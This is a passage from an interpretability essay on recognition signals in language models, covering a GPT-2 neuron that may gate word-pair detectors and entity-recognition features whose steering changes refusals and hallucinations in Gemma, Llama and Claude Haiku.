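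Alternatively, neuron 2946 could act on later layers. It is active on known pairs, so detectors would have to be suppressed when it is inactive. Suppose each detector in a later layer has its bias lowered by 0.3 and a connection of strength 0.15 from neuron 2946. On a known pair, the neuron's usual activation of about 2 adds 0.3 and cancels the lower bias. On an unknown pair it adds nothing, so the detector needs stronger input to activate. GPT-2 takes several layers to finish merging split words, so such a signal could still affect the later steps.

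*Rotations in superposition* tests the same principle in a hand-built network. Each circuit has to rotate a two-dimensional vector, but only when its "On-indicator", α, is 1. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector and lies between −1 and 1, the circuit computes

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

When α is 1, this equals (r + 1) − 1 = r, so the signal passes unchanged. When α is 0, it equals ReLU(r − 1), which is zero. The circuits also remove any error smaller than 0.25 from the indicators at every layer.

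The experiment packed 557 circuits of four neurons each into layers of 1,000 neurons, so the circuits needed more than twice as many neurons as each layer had. With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for four of the five rotations, and all 557 did so for the first two. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation.

The failures started in the gates. Once the noise was large enough to switch on the indicators of inactive circuits, their neurons added more noise, which switched on still more neurons. The post calls this a "seizure". In a comment, a co-author puts the reliable range at T(d/D)² below 0.004. That allows 250 circuits in this network, no more than its 1,000 neurons could hold without superposition. In layers of 10,000 neurons, the same limit would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing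 neurons.

A recognition signal should be easier to keep free of interference than these indicators, because marking a pair as known needs only one direction in the residual stream. The hand-built network had to store 557 indicators in superposition. One commenter on the post cites GPT-2's recognition neuron as an example of a simple early step that gates a more complex computation, but this is still a guess.

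*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a gate that makes no errors. The construction divides each layer into blocks and allows exactly one circuit to be active. A label in the input identifies the block that the circuit should use next, and a huge negative bias turns off all the others. The circuit alternates between two blocks, performing a different step of its computation each time. This works because the input already identifies the circuit, whereas a signal that only marks a pair as known could not indicate which block to use.

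Newer models have another option. Many use MLPs in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, at least one of which may first pass through a nonlinear function. The simplest version is the bilinear layer, which Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes as

(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists of readings entry by entry. If one reading is a recognition signal of 0 or 1 and the other is the evidence for a pair, an unknown pair gives zero even when the evidence is at full strength. Multiplication therefore stops cross matches without a large negative bias, but it still silences the detector for any known pair that recognition misses. It also has no threshold of its own, so a stray reading of 0.1 passes unchanged when the gate is open. GPT-2's MLPs use GELU and cannot multiply two readings in this way.

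### Evidence from neurons that suppress or gate

Some evidence suggests that trained models have neurons of the right general kind. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified the neurons of 12 models with multiplying MLPs by comparing the directions they read with the directions they write. A "depletion" neuron removes a direction that it detects. A "conditional depletion" neuron does so only when another reading switches it on, and a gate for unwanted pair signals could work this way.

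In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the neurons write to a direction close to one they read, and in layers 7 to 11 half of them do. More than 80% of these neurons are "conditional enrichment" neurons, which strengthen what they detect under some condition. Suppressing neurons are less common and appear mainly in later layers. GPT-2 seems to differ, since Gurnee and colleagues found in 2024 that its depletion neurons are mostly in earlier layers, closer to where the model would have to suppress false word pairs.

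None of this identifies a gate for known pairs. Gerstner and Schütze worked from the weights, chose their case studies from the last few layers, and left experiments that switch the neurons off for future work. They also found another way for a neuron to avoid false positives, which they call double checking. The neuron's two reading directions are almost at right angles, yet both test for the same concept. For example, a neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when both readings indicate that "well" is likely to come next, as it is after "Oh". Double checking doesn't need a shared signal because both tests happen within the same neuron.

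Suppose a detector fires only if two readings both exceed 0.5, and each reading has a full-strength signal and independent noise of 0.16. By a rough calculation, an unknown pair would set off about one detector in a million, and the detectors would miss about 0.2% of known pairs. This is nearly as good as the gate that subtracts 0.3, and it also works while a different known pair is present. However, it requires a second full-strength copy of the evidence for every pair, whereas a gate needs only one extra signal for all of them. Two copies also wouldn't stop cross matches if both add up the same two words.

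### What training rewards

Most unknown pairs in ordinary text are harmless-looking combinations such as "airport event". A false positive on one of them can affect the next prediction, so preventing it can lower the training loss, though only slightly for any single pair. If a pair occurs once in a million tokens and a false positive adds 0.01 nats to the loss each time, correcting it lowers the average loss by only 0.00000001 nats per token. But if pairs like it make up half of all tokens, one signal that corrects them all lowers the average loss by 0.005 nats per token.

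The numbers are invented, but they show why training might favour a shared signal over thousands of separate corrections. The toy network with two groups of features partly supports this idea, because training produced a broad pattern that suppressed the other group's features.

Training hardly ever penalises a false positive on an unseen combination such as "social estate", so GPT-2 cannot have learned to suppress these false positives directly. If Gibson's proposal is right, the protection must come from a rule that GPT-2 learned on common pairs and that also applies to rare ones.

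Head 7 may provide such a rule. It spreads its attention unless two words match well, so a new combination of unrelated words counts as unknown by default. The attention step of Gibson's filter rejects about 99.96% of all possible pairs.

That figure mostly reflects pairs with nothing in common, though, which are also unlikely to resemble a stored pair. The protection probably works well on random combinations but much less well on ones that closely resemble known pairs, such as "Orlando Lightning".

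### Other reasons for a recognition neuron

A model could learn neuron 2946 even if its pairs did not interfere, because knowing that a name or phrase has just ended helps predict what comes next. After "George", the next token may be a surname, but after "George Bush" it is more likely to be a verb or a comma. A neuron that responds to the ends of many known pairs could support such predictions directly.

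Thresholds and votes may also be enough without a gate. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* gives an example from training. A Bloom filter is a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set. It assigns each item a few random positions, marks the positions of every item in the set, and accepts any item whose positions are all marked. It never misses a member, but it sometimes accepts a non-member because the marks from several members happen to cover all its positions.

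The post describes a small ReLU network trained to give equal probability to a random set of tokens and almost none to the rest of a much larger vocabulary. The network gave each token its own pattern of positions, and its output closely matched that of a Bloom filter. The members stayed in the set, but a token outside it received about the same probability as a member if the members' patterns together covered all its positions. If a third of the positions are covered and each token has 12, this should happen to about two in a million of the tokens outside the set.

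The network did this without a separate membership signal. But its training data included random combinations of tokens, so false positives on unusual sets raised the loss. It also handled single tokens rather than pairs that share words. The result shows that a network can learn to keep false positives rare through thresholds alone, but not whether GPT-2 does so for word pairs.

The remaining explanation is that the signal is a by-product of attention. GPT-2 has to join split words, such as the "sap" and "iens" that Kamoda and colleagues mention, whether or not it stores too many pairs. Once a head attends to matching tokens, its output differs between known and unknown pairs. Neuron 2946 could respond to that difference whether or not the response has an important function.

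The by-product explanation needs the fewest assumptions and fits the evidence on Head 7 at least as well as the gate explanation does. Under it, attention could also protect the stored pairs without neuron 2946. More than one explanation could be true, since a signal that first arose from merging could later become useful for prediction or as a gate.

### An experiment to decide between them

Researchers would have to change the signal and observe the effect on the stored pairs to tell these explanations apart. They could recombine the words of known pairs, such as "real estate" and "social security", into "real security" and "social estate". They would also need unknown pairs that are common in text. Each pair should follow the same opening words, because those words affect Head 7's output when its attention spreads out.

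Next, the researchers would have to find the detectors in later layers for the known pairs. They should choose neurons or features whose removal changes what the model predicts after the pair. A probe would not be enough, since it can read out pairs that the model never uses.

They could then set neuron 2946 to zero on known pairs and raise it to 2 on unknown pairs. Because Gibson found several similar neurons, they should repeat both changes on the whole group. They could also force Head 7 to attend to the previous token on unknown pairs while holding the recognition neurons at their normal values. As a control, they could add a random vector of the same size to the residual stream.

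| Explanation | Recognition neurons raised on unknown pairs | Head 7 focused on unknown pairs, recognition neurons held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons act as a gate | Many more false positives in later layers | Few extra false positives in later layers |
| The signal helps prediction directly | Predictions change, but the detectors hardly do | No clear expectation |
| Thresholds and votes are enough | Little change in the detectors | Little change in the detectors |
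| The signal is a by-product of attention | Little change | Many more false positives if attention itself protects the pairs |

Setting the neurons to zero on known pairs would also test whether they act as a gate. If they do, the detectors for many unrelated pairs should weaken. If only a few weaken, the neurons may simply supply evidence for those pairs. To separate gating from a direct effect on prediction, the researchers should also measure the loss twice, once with the change reaching only the detectors and once with it reaching only the model's output.

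A positive result would show that GPT-2 uses the signal as a gate, but not that it learned the gate because of superposition. To test why models learn it, researchers could train small multi-layer transformers on artificial word pairs, varying the number of pairs while keeping the number of neurons fixed. If the models learn the signal to control interference, it should grow stronger as pairs are added, whereas a signal learned to help prediction should appear even when there are enough neurons for every pair to have its own.

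## Signals for known and unknown names in larger models

Gibson never changed neuron 2946 to see what else in GPT-2 would change. Other researchers have run this kind of experiment on larger models, using signals for names. They wanted to understand hallucination, in which a model invents an answer about a person or thing it has no facts about.

### Finding the features

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for recognition signals in Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature, and many match something a person can name.

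The researchers collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had the models complete sentences about them, such as one naming the director of "12 Angry Men". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

The study compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. It scored each feature by its smallest difference across the four kinds of entity, so a feature that worked only for films would score badly. The highest-scoring features came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". "Turquoise Submarine" recombines familiar words much as "real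 security" does, which suggests that the signal can separate some near misses from known names. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often it does.

As a further check, the researchers used 283 songs released after August 2024, which the models should not know. They also tested whether the features only measure how predictable a name's last token is, since "Jordan" is easy to guess after "Michael". On ordinary web text, the correlation between the features and the token's predicted probability never exceeded 0.07.

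### Steering refusals and attention

Ferrando and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the question. They used the chat versions, which can decline to answer, although the autoencoders for Gemma were trained on the base model.

On 100 questions about unknown entities, raising the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. Raising the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly, but led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

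The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At moderate steering strengths, it replied that it did not have that information. At a strength of 500, however, it called him a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths its replies became garbled.

Steering also changed how strongly later attention heads attended to the name. As in the Pythia model that Nanda and colleagues studied, early heads combine a name's tokens at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the position where the answer forms. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature lowered their attention even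 to known names, and raising the known-entity feature increased their attention to unknown ones.

The table gives the results for new songs and the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which steering shifted attention significantly more than a random feature did.

| Model | New songs that activate the known-entity feature | New songs that activate the unknown-entity feature | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
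|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In the 9B model, the second-best unknown-entity feature passed nine of the ten comparisons, so the poor result for the best one may not mean much. A bigger limitation is that in both Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature stays off for almost half of new songs, so a gate that relied on this feature alone would often fail to close.

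### A default refusal that known names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used transcoder features like those in the one-layer model described earlier and drew attribution graphs for single prompts. These graphs estimate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output.

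When Haiku completed a sentence about which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing as a question, it apologised and replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name. In the second case, features related to sport still promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect.

These "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so refusal is the default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this input, and they also seem to activate by default whenever a name appears. For "Michael Jordan", features specific to him activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features, so the model can answer "Basketball".

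Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by raising or lowering groups of features.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Known-answer and known-entity features raised | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Known-answer features lowered | Haiku sometimes gives replies such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Unknown-name features raised | No refusal |
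| A paper by Josh Batson | Known-answer features raised | Haiku invents an answer instead of declining |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Known-answer features strongly lowered | Haiku eventually declines instead of inventing an answer |

The third row does not fit this account, because raising the unknown-name features should have strengthened the refusal. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and the researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

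A later note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) suggests that "I don't know" features can activate even when the model has the answer. Haiku normally simplifies the square root of 27 correctly. When told to act as a preschool student, it said it did not know, and the features for role-playing as a child had increased the activation of the "I don't know" features. The note relies on one attribution graph and presents the result as preliminary. If it holds, these features track whether the assistant should give an answer rather than whether the model has one stored.

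### When a familiar name switches the refusal off wrongly

The circuit failed on the Karpathy question. Asked for one of his papers, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the refusal even though Haiku lacked the fact needed to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, none of the known-answer features were active, and Haiku declined to answer.

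Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, provide a rough estimate of how many invented answers begin with false recognition, based on 12,293 factual prompts. They blocked attention from the name to the position where the answer forms and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if blocking changed the predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, meaning that the model had drawn on something it had learned about the name. An example is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago".

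In Llama 3 8B, 16% of the wrong answers were associated. This may be an undercount, because many correct answers must also fall below the average used as the cut-off. Associated errors were more common for famous subjects, making up 1% of all answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 14% of those about the most-viewed. Other errors made up 34% of answers about the most-viewed subjects, so nearly three in ten wrong answers about them were associated.

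Inside the model, associated errors look much like correct recall. Existing detection methods scored 0.48 to 0.69 on them, where 0.5 is chance, but 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues also trained models to refuse questions that led to one kind of error while still answering those they got right. The models refused 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors and 33% of those that led to associated ones. The study did not measure known-entity features directly, but the results are what one would expect if a familiar name activated these features whether or not the model had stored the requested fact.

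Recent models still invent answers about things that do not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests this with programming requests, some of which involve plausible but nonexistent entities. Across all the models tested, 66% of the hallucinations were confident inventions. In others, the model pointed out a problem but carried on anyway, which suggests that a model can detect that something is wrong without acting on it. This pattern was more common in models that hallucinated less, although the correlation was modest (−0.46, p = 0.06).

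### Smaller effects at ordinary strengths

Large interventions on a signal can produce effects that the signal never has in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, checked the two features from Gemma 2 2B for this. They reproduced the original steering result, with refusals on unknown entities rising from 33% to 79%. But when they set the unknown-entity feature to a high value within its natural range, and only at the end of the name, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it beyond that range at the same token raised refusals by 12 points.

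Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions. "Installing" gives a known name the value from an unknown one, and "removing" does the reverse. If a feature accounted for the whole difference in refusals between known and unknown names, each swap would shift refusals by 100% of that difference. Besides the two features, they tested a direction made from the average difference between activations on known and unknown names.

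| Signal | Model | Effect of installing | Effect of removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

No single feature had an effect clearly different from zero. The average difference had a larger effect. In Llama, installing it was almost enough to produce the refusals, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it had a much larger effect than installing it.

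These figures may understate how much the models use recognition, because each swap affected only one token in one layer. Che and Li tested a different direction, which controls whether a model refuses an instruction. Removing it at one place lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45.

A test with names showed a similar weakness in the known-entity feature. Gemma's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream at the end of the name from the common-name version to the alias version recovered the gain, but copying only the known-entity feature's value recovered none of it.

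Other attempts to control refusals through recognition had mixed results. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) separated real from invented entities perfectly in Gemma 2 2B from layer 5 onwards. Many of the invented names, such as "Norlandia", are easy to spot, but one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly. But steering along the average difference between real and invented entities reduced refusals instead of increasing them, and amplifying an autoencoder feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals. That feature came from layer 22, whereas Ferrando and colleagues steered one in layer 15, which may partly explain the different outcome.

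Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a recognition feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. It separated known from unknown entities fairly well, with a score of 0.81, but steering it did not improve the model's refusals. Switching off 200 features together raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero, while switching off random sets did not have this effect. The model thus invented more without getting better at judging when to refuse.

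*Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder) reports directions for invented facts that change a model's behaviour with little disruption. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds steering into a training method that reduces hallucination. Such methods can be useful even if the model does not normally rely on the direction they change.

### What the signals suppress

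Together, the interventions show that recognition can control later computation, including how strongly attention heads read the facts stored about a name. It remains doubtful how much single features do this at their normal strengths. Gibson's proposal also requires the signal to silence detectors for other names or pairs. None of these experiments measured that, since they recorded only refusals, answers and attention.

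In some cases, the signal seems to affect only how the answer begins. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B along directions that separate refusals from invented answers. Pushing towards refusal made most invented answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these became real refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its activations, produced real refusals equally often. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore affected whether the model attempted an answer, while the stored facts remained available.

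The order of events in Haiku also complicates the comparison with GPT-2. Features specific to Michael Jordan activate the general known-entity features, so the model identifies the name before recognizing it as known. If "Michael Batkin" falsely activated the Jordan features, they could activate the known-entity features too, which would reinforce the misidentification. In Gibson's circuit, the model can recognize a pair without identifying it first.

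The attention results fit the proposal better. Suppose "Michael Batkin" weakly activates some of the facts stored for Michael Jordan. If later heads attend less to unknown names, less of the false "basketball" signal reaches the answer, even if the detectors have already misfired. But reduced attention would also make sense without interference, because an unknown name has few useful facts to copy.

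Training to refuse cannot be the original reason for these signals, since Ferrando and colleagues found them in models that had not had chat training. The signals could have developed because they help with ordinary prediction, as with neuron 2946. After a known name, a model can often predict a specific fact, while after an unknown one it does better to spread its probability over many plausible answers.

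Researchers could adapt the experiment suggested for GPT-2. They would raise the unknown-entity feature within its natural range on names such as "Michael Batkin", then measure how strongly features specific to Michael Jordan activate in later layers. If the unknown-entity feature helps control interference, any false activation of the Michael Jordan features should fall.
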